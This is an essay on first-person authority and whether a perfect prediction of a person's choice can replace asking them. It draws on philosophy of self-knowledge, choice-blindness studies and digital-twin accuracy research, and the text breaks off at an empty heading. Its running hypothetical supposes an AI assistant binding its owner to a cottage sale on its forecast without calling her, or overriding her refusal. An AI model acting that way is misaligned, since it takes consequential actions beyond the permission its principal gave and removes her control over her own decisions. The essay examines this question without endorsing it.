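# First-person authority and whether predicting a person's choice can replace asking them

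## The question and the terms it needs

First-person authority is the special standing that a person's statements about their own mind have compared with what anyone else says about it. If a woman says that she is tired or that she wants to move house, other people usually take her word for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes have thought that people know their own minds in a markedly different way from the way they know the rest of the world, though these philosophers disagree about what the difference is. Software that predicts what a particular person would say or choose raises the further, practical question of whether a good enough prediction removes the need to ask that person.

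Suppose that Ana owns a cottage and an AI assistant handles her correspondence. At nine in the evening, a buyer sends an offer for the cottage that expires at midnight. The assistant is able to accept in Ana's name, and an acceptance would bind her. She has never told it whether it may sell. Its model of her, which has never been wrong, predicts that she would accept. Ana is out at dinner, but she has her phone with her and would answer a call. May the assistant accept the offer without calling her?

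Some people will think the call is a formality, since everyone knows how it would end. Others will think the sale is Ana's decision because she owns the cottage, however well anyone can guess her answer. Defining a few terms helps show what they disagree about.

### Ana's word and the model's forecast

An avowal is a person's own present-tense statement of what they want, intend or believe. If Ana says "I want to sell", her statement is an avowal. If her friend says "Ana wants to sell", that statement is about the same fact but is not an avowal. First-person authority is the standing that only Ana's statement has.

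Falvey (2000), in *The Basis of First-Person Authority*, illustrates how people ordinarily treat what others say about their own minds. He told a colleague that he believed a student's dissertation was ready for approval, and the colleague asked why. The colleague wanted reasons for approving the dissertation, and asking for evidence that Falvey really held the belief would have sounded presumptuous. Falvey also distinguishes avowals from symptoms. He might infer that a friend is depressed from her repeated disparaging remarks about herself, which treats her words as evidence, but a friend who avows how she feels is simply telling him. First-person authority has limits, because people lie and sometimes deceive themselves. If Ana says "I want to sell", nobody would normally ask her how she knows, but a sister who has watched her change her mind every spring might have good grounds for doubt.

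This authority concerns what people say and how others receive it. Philosophers often use the term first-person privilege, by contrast, for the idea that people are better placed than others to know their own minds. Barz (2018), in *Is There Anything to the Authority Thesis?*, insists on a similar separation, and then doubts that anyone can state the claim about authority so that it is both true and philosophically interesting. He considers the suggestion that self-descriptions enjoy a presumption of truth, meaning that a hearer with no good reason to doubt them may believe them without further evidence. But descriptions of other people seem to enjoy the same presumption. Barz imagines asking a stranger in a university department where an acquaintance is, and hearing that the man has collapsed with a stabbing pain in his chest. If travellers may believe strangers who give them directions,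 Barz may believe this stranger, even though the stranger is describing someone else's pain. A philosopher who demands positive evidence before believing any testimony will have to demand it for self-descriptions as well.

That argument works well against the idea that avowals carry a special licence when nobody else has spoken. Ana's case raises a question that Barz treats only briefly, which is whether her word outranks that of somebody well informed about her. Her word usually outranks an ordinary friend's, perhaps because she is the more reliable source. But reliability can't explain why it would outrank the prediction of a model that is never wrong about what she would say. Either she has no such authority in that case, or her authority has some other basis. Lawlor's *Elusive reasons*, for instance, ties authority partly to agency, to the link between what people say they want and the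 attitudes that govern their further choices.

The model's output is a prediction, whereas Ana would make a decision on the phone. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026) explains the difference with a sports match. A player may predict that she will lose because her opponent is better. She may also decide to lose by throwing the match, perhaps to save her strength. Either way she expects to lose, but she has answered different questions for different reasons. To predict is to answer whether something will happen, and the relevant reasons are evidence. To decide is to answer whether to do something, and the relevant reasons are considerations for and against doing it. Anyone, including Ana, can ask whether she will accept the offer. Only Ana can ask whether to accept it in the sense that her answer is her intention to sell. The assistant can decide whether to send the acceptance, but that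 is a decision about its own action.

Hieronymi holds that predicting a choice and making it remain distinct even when the prediction is certain. The two still interact, however. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler describe the general difficulty that people have to consider evidence when they decide, without turning the decision into an estimate of what they will do. Ana would face this difficulty if the assistant rang and read her the forecast. She could take it into account, but she would still have to decide whether to sell.

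English speakers use "decision" and "choice" loosely. Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, reserves "decision" for the situation a person faces and "choice" for the option they select. In Ana's case it is easier to keep Hieronymi's usage, where "decision" means her settling the matter, and to use "choice" for the option she settles on.

To prefer one thing to another is to want it more. Ana prefers to sell the cottage if she wants to sell it on the terms offered more than she wants to keep it. She can have this preference without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard view on which a standing desire consists at least partly in dispositions to act, reason and feel in certain ways. For example, someone who wants lemonade is disposed to go to the refrigerator if they believe there is lemonade in it. Ana's preference may have existed for months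 in her tendency to groan at each repair bill and slow down in front of estate agents' windows.

A principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts, so Ana is the principal and the assistant is her agent. A perfect predictor is a system that, by stipulation, is never wrong about what a given person would answer or choose. If the assistant's model were a perfect predictor of Ana, its forecast that she would say yes on the phone could not be wrong.

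### Four things a model of Ana could predict

The phrase "never wrong about her" doesn't specify what the model predicts. It might predict what Ana wants now, what she would say if the phone rang, what she would choose after thinking it over, or whether she would approve once the sale had gone through. These predictions match in the basic example, but they would differ if the details of the evening changed a little.

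| What the model predicts | Ana's evening | In favour of selling? |
|---|---|---|
| Her present preference | For months she has wanted to be rid of the upkeep | Yes |
| The answer she would give | Her brother, who loves the cottage, is sitting next to her at dinner | No |
| The choice she would make after thinking | With her accounts in front of her, she would see that summer lettings could pay for the upkeep | No |
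| Her approval afterwards | A year later she would be glad to have only one roof to worry about | Yes |

Even if a model's predictions were right in every row, the assistant would still have no instruction about which one to act on, and a more accurate model would not supply one.

In medicine, a patient's present preference can differ from the choice she would make if informed. Medical Xpress (2012) reported a study in which 40% fewer patients preferred surgery for benign prostate disease once they knew about the risk of sexual dysfunction. Acting on a perfect prediction of what those patients first wanted would have given many of them an operation they did not want once they understood it. They changed their minds because they learned a new fact. This matters for the third row of the table, because "after thinking" is incomplete unless it specifies what the person learns while she thinks.

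Philosophers who write about hypothetical consent, the consent a person would give under conditions that do not actually hold, face the same problem of specifying the conditions. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) starts from three examples. An unconscious patient would have agreed to a blood transfusion had she been conscious. A walker about to step on an unstable bridge would have agreed to be held back had he known its state. A citizen would have agreed to the authority of the state had he been rational. These conditions are very different, and asking what the citizen would agree to if he were rational is close to asking what there is good reason to agree to. "Ana would accept" also leaves its conditions unstated. It could mean that she would accept if someone rang her at dinner, if she knew what the cottage next door had sold for, or if she were less tired.

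What people say beforehand can also be a poor guide to what happens later. MDedge's *Physician, know thy patient before recommending treatment* describes a study in which investigators asked patients just before an appointment which option they were leaning toward if their diagnosis turned out to be positive. Of the 44 who preferred active surveillance (monitoring the disease without treating it yet), 55% went on to have active treatment. These patients had received a diagnosis and talked with a urologist in between, so the figure reflects new information and professional advice as well as changes of mind.

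A person's answer can also depart from what they care about most deeply. Enoch discusses a patient with a serious religious commitment against transfusions who, in danger of death, would give in and ask for one. A model of his commitments and a model of his answers would give opposite results. If the patient is awake and asks, Enoch thinks the doctors should treat him, though possibly for reasons unrelated to this contrast. If the patient is unconscious, Enoch is unsure of the right verdict.

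Approval afterwards is the hardest of the four to pin down, partly because a person can approve of an outcome but not of how it came about. Enoch mentions an example by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which an absent colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. It would be correct to predict both that he would say yes and that he will be annoyed. Ana could likewise be delighted with the price and furious that nobody rang her. People also often come to accept what has happened. If Ana would be content in a year's time whether or not the cottage had been sold, her future contentment gives the assistant no reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

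### Three jobs of a phone call

Calling Ana would do at least three things, and ordinary conversation does them all at once, which is why people seldom tell them apart.

Ana's answer would be evidence of what she wants. "Evidence" is meant broadly here, since Falvey points out that an avowal informs its hearer directly and is not a clue to be interpreted. In this broad sense, Ana's "yes" and the model's forecast are both evidence, and one can compare them for accuracy, speed and cost.

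The call would also prompt Ana to settle what she wants, so asking the question may change the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an objection of this kind that Nishi Shah and David Velleman raised about belief. Someone who is asked "Do you believe there will be a third world war?" will probably start thinking about geopolitics, and may form a belief they did not have before. Philosophers dispute how far desires work the same way. But Ana could easily have no view about selling until the assistant gives her a specific sum. She then thinks about the roof, her brother and the money, and ten minutes later she has a preference. A model might correctly predict that preference, but if nobody calls, Ana will not have done the thinking that leads to it.

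The call would also obtain her permission. In Enoch's terms, a person who consents exercises a normative power, an ability to change what other people may do. The fact that she would have consented does not mean she has exercised it. Whether a forecast could still justify the sale is a separate question from whether it is true.

In ordinary life, the three jobs are not always done together. If the assistant finds a message in which Ana tells a friend "I want to sell the cottage", it has evidence of what she wants, but she has not given anyone permission to sell. If an accountant asks her over lunch whether she would sell it, she may make up her mind, but the accountant gains no right to sell it. If she had told the assistant in January to accept any offer above a certain figure, it would have permission to do so in June even if it did not know what she wanted by then.

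"Can prediction replace asking?" is therefore three separate questions. The first, about evidence, is whether the assistant can learn as much from the model as from asking Ana. The second, about settling, is whether a conclusion Ana would have reached can stand in for one she has reached. The third, about permission, is whether the fact that she would say yes can ever entitle someone to act as if she had said it. A person could consistently answer yes to the first and no to the other two.

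Different rows of the table also matter for each job. If Ana said "no" on the phone while her brother was listening, her answer would be weak evidence of her preference but a fully valid refusal of permission. An assistant that sold the cottage anyway, because it judged that she did not really mean it, would have overridden her.

### Why philosophers stipulate a perfect predictor

In real life, the most obvious reason to call Ana is that the model might be mistaken, and that reason is strong enough to hide any others. Assuming a perfect predictor removes it, so we can see whether other reasons remain. If selling the cottage without asking her is still wrong, we have to look at whether she settled the matter or gave permission, since the prediction was correct. If nothing seems wrong, asking probably mattered only as a way of finding out what she would say.

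Ana's infallible model is far-fetched, but it is useful for much the same reasons that Gallow gives for using foreknowledge in his work on decisions. He concedes that some of the lessons are familiar from more ordinary cases of reliable prediction. He keeps foreknowledge because other lessons require it and because it makes the familiar ones more striking. A model that was right 99 times in 100 would raise most of the same questions, but people discussing it would keep returning to the one case it got wrong.

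If there is a reason to ask people even when the prediction of their choice cannot fail, that reason also applies to fallible systems, where the risk of error is a further reason to ask. But if the reason disappears when prediction is perfect, we can't conclude anything about whether an existing system may skip asking, since every existing system can be wrong.

Ana's model has never been wrong, but it could still make mistakes. Suppose it has made 300 predictions and all of them came true. If its real error rate were *p* and the cases were independent, the chance of such a record would be (1 − *p*)^300. That chance is still 5% when *p* is about 0.01, so the record cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, that the model errs about once in a hundred times. The calculation also assumes that the new case resembles the old ones. If the 300 predictions were about restaurants, train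 times and replies to invitations, they are very weak evidence of how well the model would predict a decision about the sale of a cottage. The record also contains only predictions that someone was able to check. Predictions of Ana's answers and choices can be checked against what she says and does, but predictions of her unspoken preferences cannot, at least not directly.

A verdict about the stipulated case is also not a rule for institutions. In his own discussion, Enoch supposes that one can tell a person's deep commitments from their passing desires. He notes that having a state diagnose its citizens' commitments this way would raise serious political problems, which he leaves for a less abstract stage of the argument. Assistants like Ana's would raise a similar worry. In the thought experiment, everyone knows that the model is right. In practice, at nine in the evening, neither Ana's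 brother nor the buyer could tell a perfect prediction from a confident but mistaken one, and Ana would not know that anyone had made a prediction.

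## Avowals as knowledge

If Ana's word about what she wants outranks her friend's only because she is better informed, then a source better informed than Ana could take her place. The argument has two premises:

1. Avowals have authority because the speaker knows her own mind better than other people do.
2. A predictor could know her mind as well as she does, or better.
3. So what the predictor reports about her could have the same authority as her avowals.

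Anyone who dislikes the idea that software knows things can replace "know" with "be reliably right about" without weakening the argument. The argument concerns only the first purpose of the phone call, finding out what Ana wants. Suppose she says at dinner "I want to sell", but the model predicts that she wants to keep the cottage. If the argument is sound, a friend who wants the truth should believe whichever has the better record of being right about what she wants.

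The first premise has plenty of support. Falvey, for example, thinks people accept avowals because they believe speakers know their own thoughts and feelings. But "knows better" covers two ideas, which Byrne distinguishes in *Knowing What I Want*. People have privileged access to their own minds if their beliefs about themselves are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about others. They have peculiar access if they can find out about themselves in a way that nobody else can use. Someone could have peculiar access without privileged access. Doyle (2021) remarks in *There's Something About Authority* that introspection could resemble an unreliable witness who talks to nobody but you. So peculiar access to her own desires wouldn't be enough to protect Ana's authority, because a predictor using methods open to others could be right more often.

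Byrne thinks that people do have privileged access. In his example, an office worker called Jim believes that he wants tea and that his colleague Pam wants coffee. Jim is unlikely to be wrong about the tea, but he could easily be wrong about Pam, who is heading for the kitchen but has already had her coffee and wants a biscuit. Byrne adds that Jim earns this authority by what he does next, since he will drink the tea and be visibly satisfied. But Byrne concedes that it would be quite normal to question whether Jim really wants to run the company or stay single for ever. Selling a family cottage seems closer to those cases than to the tea.

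### How people find out what they want

One explanation of Ana's advantage treats self-knowledge as a kind of perception. John Locke compared it to an internal sense, and in the twentieth century David Armstrong held that the mind contains a scanner for its own states. On this account, the scanner detects Ana's desire to sell and causes her to believe that she wants to sell. Nobody else's scanner is connected to her desires, so her access to them is peculiar to her. Whether it is also the most accurate depends on how well the scanner works. Only a feverish person can feel her own temperature from the inside, but a thermometer measures it more accurately. If a model with ten years of Ana's messages were right about her desires more often than her scanner was, she would have no grounds, on this account, for insisting on her own view of them.

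There may be no inner scanner that detects our own mental states. Byrne argues that if there were, it could break while a person's other ways of knowing her mind still worked. She might then know what she believed but have to infer from her scratching that her shin itched. No one with this condition seems to have been found.

Gilbert Ryle and, more recently, Peter Carruthers explain self-knowledge without the scanner. They hold that people learn about their own minds in the same way that they learn about other people's. When Ana groans at a repair bill, she hears it just as a friend would and draws the same conclusion. She is usually better informed than the friend, but only because she has observed more of her own behavior, and a machine with complete records could have more data than she does. Ana has probably forgotten most of what she said about the cottage last spring, while the assistant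 still has the messages.

Lawlor's *Knowing What One Wants* (2009) describes inference from a richer kind of evidence. A young mother, Katherine, is watching her son sleep when the words "have another" go through her head. She begins to notice that, while putting away clothes he has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, and that she feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. Lawlor calls such experiences internal promptings. Katherine infers their likely cause, then tries out the sentence "I want another child" to see whether it brings a sense of ease or resistance. Quassim Cassam, who also considers inference a basic source of self-knowledge, has taken up this example, and The Philosophers' Magazine's *What Do You Really Want?* counts Katherine's conclusion as substantial self-knowledge.

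A model of Katherine would lack most of the promptings, because she never told anyone about the envy. It might make up for this with a longer record and no stake in the answer. Whether the model or Katherine would do better is an empirical question, but Lawlor's description gives some reason for caution about Katherine's answer. If she never reaches one, Lawlor expects her to feel pressure eventually to settle on one that fits her inaction, such as "I wanted it, but not enough". She could easily be mistaken if she ascribes a want to herself for that reason.

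Sometimes, though, people find out what they want by looking at something other than themselves. Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, imagines a hungry diner who reads the menu to discover what he wants. Byrne's theory explains this in general terms. He starts with belief and proposes a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. To find out whether she believes that the roof leaks, Ana considers the roof. If she concludes that it leaks, she may also conclude that she believes it does. This second belief must be true even if the roof is sound, because she couldn't have reasoned from the premise that it leaks without believing it. The rule doesn't work for other people's beliefs, since the presence of a coin in Byrne's pocket is no evidence that Pam believes it is there.

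For desire, the corresponding step goes from "this is a desirable option" to "I want this". Ana thinks about the price and the freedom from upkeep, judges that selling would be desirable, and concludes that she wants to sell. This step is less safe than the one for belief, because Ana can judge that clearing the gutters would be highly desirable and still have no wish to do it. But the judgement and the desire usually go together, which would be enough for knowledge in ordinary cases.

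An outsider can't use this method on Ana, since the fact that selling is desirable doesn't show that she wants to sell. But a model could predict which options she would judge desirable, and it could also detect cases in which her desires differ from those judgements. For example, she may have persuaded herself that selling is sensible and concluded that she wants to sell, while every message she has written about the garden suggests that she doesn't. A predictor could therefore do better on desires than someone who applied Byrne's rule correctly, although on beliefs it could at best match them.

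### Scoring a model against the person

All three accounts therefore leave room for the second premise. Parrott's *Expressing First-Person Authority* also cites some evidence from psychological research that close friends and family are often as well placed as the person herself. It is harder to show that a model does better than Ana, because somebody has to decide what counts as the right answer.

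If a model's predictions are tested against what Ana says she wants, the model can at best match her, because every disagreement counts as its error. Showing that she was wrong and the model right requires a standard other than her word. Byrne's remark about Jim suggests checking whether she goes after the thing and is satisfied when she gets it. This works well for tea, where Jim can try a cup and leave it. But Ana can't sell the cottage and also keep it to compare, and she might end up content either way. Evidence that a model is right where the person is wrong would therefore be good for small, repeated wants and weak for large, unrepeatable ones, which are also the wants people most often get wrong.

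### Two mechanics and a telepath

Even a model that passed such tests would have Ana's authority only if having the same knowledge were enough to have the same authority. Parrott doubts that it is. If two mechanics know equally much about an engine, a customer has no more reason to defer to one than to the other. But A. J. Ayer imagined a telepath who could read another person's attitudes as reliably as that person could report them, and still thought the person would be the final authority. Parrott agrees, and thinks the person would also be the final authority if a devoted therapist had learned everything about their attitudes by ordinary observation.

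He also argues that a mechanic who says the timing belt has gone becomes more credible by mentioning that 90% of cars of this make need a new one after 150,000 miles. But suppose a man says he believes a colleague is out to get him, and offers as evidence of this belief that his therapist has diagnosed him as paranoid and that he has noticed himself watching people furtively. His hearers become less inclined to take his word that he believes it, although the evidence is good.

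Parrott says these contrasts give a reason to look beyond knowledge but are not conclusive. The second contrast doesn't hold for every kind of want. If Katherine said "I must want another child, because I can't put these clothes away", few people would trust her less for giving the evidence. The telepath is a harder case for the inheritance argument, but it causes difficulty for Parrott too. He defines deferring to someone as treating what she says as more likely to be true than what others say. If the telepath is exactly as reliable as Ana, nobody can consistently think that Ana is more likely to be right. Either Ayer's verdict is mistaken, or authority involves something other than likelihood, or Ana's saying that she wants to sell helps to make it true. Parrott takes the second option. On his account, a person can determine her own attitudes by judging what they ought to be. Nobody else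 has this power over her attitudes, and her avowals express it. Those who think authority is only knowledge have to say that Ayer was mistaken.

### Davidson's presumption

Donald Davidson's 1984 paper "First Person Authority" explains this authority without assuming that Ana has better access to anything. In Barz's reconstruction, the argument starts from the fact that people communicate with each other. They couldn't do so unless hearers presumed that speakers know what their own words mean, and knowing what one's words mean amounts to knowing what one thinks. So anybody who wants to communicate with Ana has to presume that she knows what she thinks and take her avowals at face value.

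A predictor could not acquire this presumption by collecting more data, because it covers only what speakers say about their own attitudes. Suppose the assistant reports "Ana wants to sell". If Davidson's argument applies to software at all, it requires the hearer to presume that the assistant uses its words meaningfully. It doesn't require the hearer to presume that the report is true, just as it wouldn't if Ana's brother had made it.

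But the presumption protects Ana less than this might suggest. She can know what "I want to sell" means and be wrong about whether she wants to, just as Katherine understands "I want another child" while still wondering whether it is true. The step from knowing what one means to knowing what one thinks is more plausible for belief, because someone who knows what a sentence means and knows that she accepts it thereby knows one of her beliefs. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, points out that even if nobody could make sense of a speaker who was usually wrong about her own attitudes, the same is true of a speaker who was usually wrong about what she saw, and reports of what people see have no special authority. Ana may have to be right about most of her wants for her words to be intelligible, but the model could still be right about the cottage.

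### Barz's dilemma

Barz thinks all these explanations are premature, since nobody has managed to state what they are supposed to explain. He sets three requirements for a statement of first-person authority. It must be true of a large share of avowals, it must not be true of what people say about others, and it must describe something puzzling enough to need philosophy and not just psychology.

One proposed account of first-person authority is that a hearer cannot rationally doubt a sincere and competent avowal. Barz's counterexample is an initiation prank in which the members of a club threaten a newcomer with a red-hot poker and then press an ice cube to her stomach. She shouts that she is in pain, and they have good reason to doubt it. The claim does hold for "I am thinking that *p*", in the thin sense of having the thought in mind, but few avowals are like that. Another proposal, that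 avowals are presumed true, fails because descriptions of other people seem to be presumed true as well, as discussed earlier. People may simply be less willing to question avowals, but then psychologists can explain why. Every exact statement of first-person authority therefore turns out to be either interesting but false or true but minor.

Doyle replies that it takes more to reject an avowal than to reject other statements. If a friend tells you that Tom is upset about a baseball result, and you know that Tom doesn't care for baseball, you may disbelieve the friend without knowing how he came to be wrong. If the friend says that he himself wants coffee, and you know that he never drinks it, you may disbelieve him only if you also have evidence for an explanation of his error, for instance that he is drunk or trying to fit in.

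If Doyle is right, Ana has protection against an opaque model, because a bare output that she doesn't want to sell is evidence against what she says but doesn't explain how she went wrong. Barz (2023), in *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*, objects with the case of Ralph, a professor who says he believes women and men are equally intelligent but whose conduct plainly shows that he doesn't. He may be lying to keep his colleagues' respect or deceiving himself to keep his own, and the evidence supports both explanations equally. On Doyle's proposal we would have to take Ralph at his word, which is absurd. If knowing that some explanation exists were enough, requiring one would add nothing, since every mistake has a cause.

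A perfect predictor of what people want would create an extreme version of Ralph's case, in which the evidence of error is conclusive but there is no explanation for the error. It would be unreasonable to refuse to believe the predictions until they were explained. Asking for an explanation does make sense when the model is fallible, because the explanation helps show whether Ana or the model is wrong. But that is a reason to be cautious about models, and it would apply equally to an opaque weather forecast.

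In *There Is Something to the Authority Thesis*, Winokur (2022) defends several other statements of the thesis. The simplest is that a hearer with no reason for doubt is more justified in believing Susan when she says she has a toothache than in believing Peggy when Peggy says Susan has one. Barz answers that the same further evidence (groaning, visible decay, a brain scan) would fully justify the hearer's belief in either case, so the initial justification must be equal. Winokur had already replied that the same evidence can add less justification when the hearer starts with more. Barz thinks this would commit Winokur to trusting Susan slightly more than Peggy even when Susan is laughing and biting into an apple, which Barz finds counterintuitive.

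Probability theory supports Winokur here. Suppose Susan's word makes a toothache 80% likely and Peggy's makes it 60% likely. Evidence that is 100 times more probable if there is a toothache raises these figures to 99.8% and 99.3%. Equally strong evidence against a toothache lowers the original figures to 3.8% and 1.5%. Strong evidence can therefore bring unequal starting probabilities close together, though we should expect a small difference in Susan's favour to remain.

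Winokur's other two proposals concern the fact that people seldom have evidence to offer for their avowals. One is that a hearer remains justified in believing an avowal even if the speaker can't say how she knows it. Barz doubts this, since hearers would stop believing Susan if she said the thought of a toothache had just popped into her head. The other is that hearers are unwilling to question avowals even though speakers can't support them. Barz doesn't find this puzzling, because people don't usually ask for reasons when they think there are none to give.

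The claim about degrees holds up best in this exchange, but it gives Ana little help against a predictor. If her word counts for more than her friend's because it is more likely to be true, a model's output could count for more than hers for the same reason.

### If authority is only knowledge

Suppose Ana answers yes-or-no questions about what she wants correctly 95% of the time, the model does so 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model alone will be right on 4.95% of questions, and Ana alone on 0.95%. So when they disagree, the model is right about 84% of the time, and a friend who cares only about the truth should side with it.

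Ana's answer would still be useful as a second opinion. The model alone gets one question in a hundred wrong, but when she and the model agree, they are wrong only about once in 1,900 times. That figure holds only if their errors are independent, and a model built mostly from Ana's statements would repeat some of her mistakes. If the model predicted her wants perfectly, her answer would add no information.

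Her authority would also vary with the subject, as a doctor's varies with the illness. She would keep it for tea and for what she feels like eating, but might lose it for her moods and for the cottage. Where she lost it, overruling her would be no ruder in principle than correcting her about the weather. If a friend read out the model's forecast and told her "You don't want to sell", she might be annoyed, but as long as the forecast was right, she could object only to how he said it.

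## How well people and models predict a person's choices

The figures of 95% for Ana and 99% for her model were illustrative. Psychologists have measured how well people know themselves, and researchers have recently begun testing language models that imitate particular people. Most of these studies measure something slightly different from what the assistant needs to know.

### Explaining a choice

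Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, ran what looked like a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it had played a part, almost everyone denied it. A similar survey of 378 people, with four different nightgowns, also found a preference for the right-hand end.

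People also reported influences that had made no difference. In another of their experiments, 152 students read a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel, some in a version without its description of a baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description had no detectable effect on how moved the readers said they were, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the scene's impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses with general theories about what affects people, which onlookers have too. They acknowledge that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from their experiments how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

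These mistakes concern the causes of a choice. Every shopper knew which pair of stockings they had picked. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. If Ana says she wants to sell because of the roof, when a friend's holiday photographs actually made her want to, she is wrong about the cause but may be right that she wants to sell. Her mistake would still matter if the assistant used her explanation to predict her response to a different offer. A model that accounted for the position effect could also have predicted the shoppers' picks better than shoppers who denied the effect.

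People do much better when they describe how they weigh the features of their options. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine features such as size and nearby traffic. They then said how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted each person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a third, where people chose between real films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

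In two further studies (the five had 1,144 participants in total), observers saw all of one participant's choices and estimated the weights that person had used, earning more for more accurate answers. The observers' correlations were still lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that an attentive observer can't learn from watching them.

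There are two reasons not to apply these results directly to Ana. First, the participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, and about half of those in the homes studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. (Without that half, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.) Second, and more importantly, the researchers treated the weights from a statistical model of each person's choices as the correct answer. Their result therefore suggests that Ana would do better than her friend, but the experiment could not have shown that she would do better than the model.

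### Choice blindness

People can also forget, or fail to notice, what they have chosen. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants pointed out only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when those they mentioned afterwards are included. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected, such as its dark hair when they had picked a blonde. The researchers called this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

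Later experiments have found very different rates of detection. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants noticed 34% of switches between neutral faces and 18% of switches between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people noticed 40.5% of the changes researchers made to their earlier ratings. The rate can be much higher when people are asked later. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants detected 19% of switches immediately but 61% at some point.

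That gap may mean that many people notice the switch and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* with a computerised version of the task. In their first experiment, 41 people each made 30 choices between colour photographs, and after eight of them the computer showed the picture the person had rejected. Participants reported 56% of the switches at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which pictures had been switched, participants correctly identified 83% of the switches they had not reported. Many said they had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the switches were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they reported the switch.

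Grassi and colleagues therefore doubt that people are as blind to their choices as the original experiment suggested. But their second experiment, in which 23 people chose between black-and-white faces, supports this doubt less well. Participants could later identify only 29% of the switches they had not reported at the time, so they had either missed or forgotten the rest. The first experiment also asked people to guess which photograph had scored higher in a competition, which isn't quite the same as asking which they preferred.

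Participants in these experiments had little reason to care which face they had picked, and Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a switch when they had been confident of their choice. Ana is unlikely to confuse selling her cottage with keeping it, but she could more easily be misled about a detail she had barely considered, such as whether she had agreed to leave the furniture.

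### What friends and computers can see

People judge some of their own traits better than others. In a 2010 study, the psychologist Simine Vazire had 165 people rate their own personalities, had friends and strangers rate them too, and compared the ratings with how the people behaved in a series of tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety, their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity, and all three groups judged talkativeness about equally well. Vazire argues that this is because anxiety is hard for others to see, while people badly want to be intelligent. A wish to sell a cottage is also hard for others to see, but Ana may like to think of herself as unsentimental, which could bias her own judgment of whether she wants to sell.

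In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared how well a computer and people's friends could judge their personalities. The computer used people's Facebook likes, and the study drew on questionnaires from 86,220 volunteers. The computer's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for friends' ratings. This was an early sign that a personal model could outdo someone who knew the person. But the researchers measured accuracy against people's own answers, so they had to treat those answers as correct.

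### How to read an accuracy of 85%

Language models made it possible to predict answers to almost any question. Researchers now use "digital twin" for a model that answers new questions as a particular person would, based on that person's earlier answers or interviews. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built the best-known early examples for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then had a language model use each person's transcript to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

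The early version of this work became known for an accuracy of 85%. This is a normalised accuracy. Participants took the survey again two weeks later, and the researchers divided the model's rate of agreement with a person by that person's rate of agreement with their own earlier answers. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, the figure doesn't mean that the model gave the right answer 85% of the time.

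Suppose Ana answers 100 questions and the model matches 70 of her answers. Two weeks later she answers the same questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them. The model's normalised accuracy is 70% divided by 80%, or 0.875. This measure divides by Ana's own consistency because it seems unfair to expect a model to agree with her more than she agrees with herself.

Normalised accuracy can make a model look better than it is, because even a crude guess gets a fairly high score. Park and colleagues give the raw rates of agreement in a revised version of their paper, which uses the newer language model Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below divides each rate by 79.5%, the average rate at which people repeated their own answers.

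| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic facts such as age and race | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The same, with a model trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% | 0.95 |

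Predicting the most common answer for everyone requires no knowledge of any individual, yet it gets a normalised score of 0.75. With the interview and surveys together, the model's raw agreement is about 13 percentage points higher than this baseline's, which shows that the model used what people had said about themselves.

The gain disappeared when money was involved. Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games with real payments, in which they decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. The model's average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and 0.27 with only demographic facts. People's own choices differed by 0.21 from one session to the next. This result is probably more relevant than the survey result to an assistant that is about to sell a cottage, although such a sale is also very different from sharing a small sum with a stranger.

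### Twins on new questions

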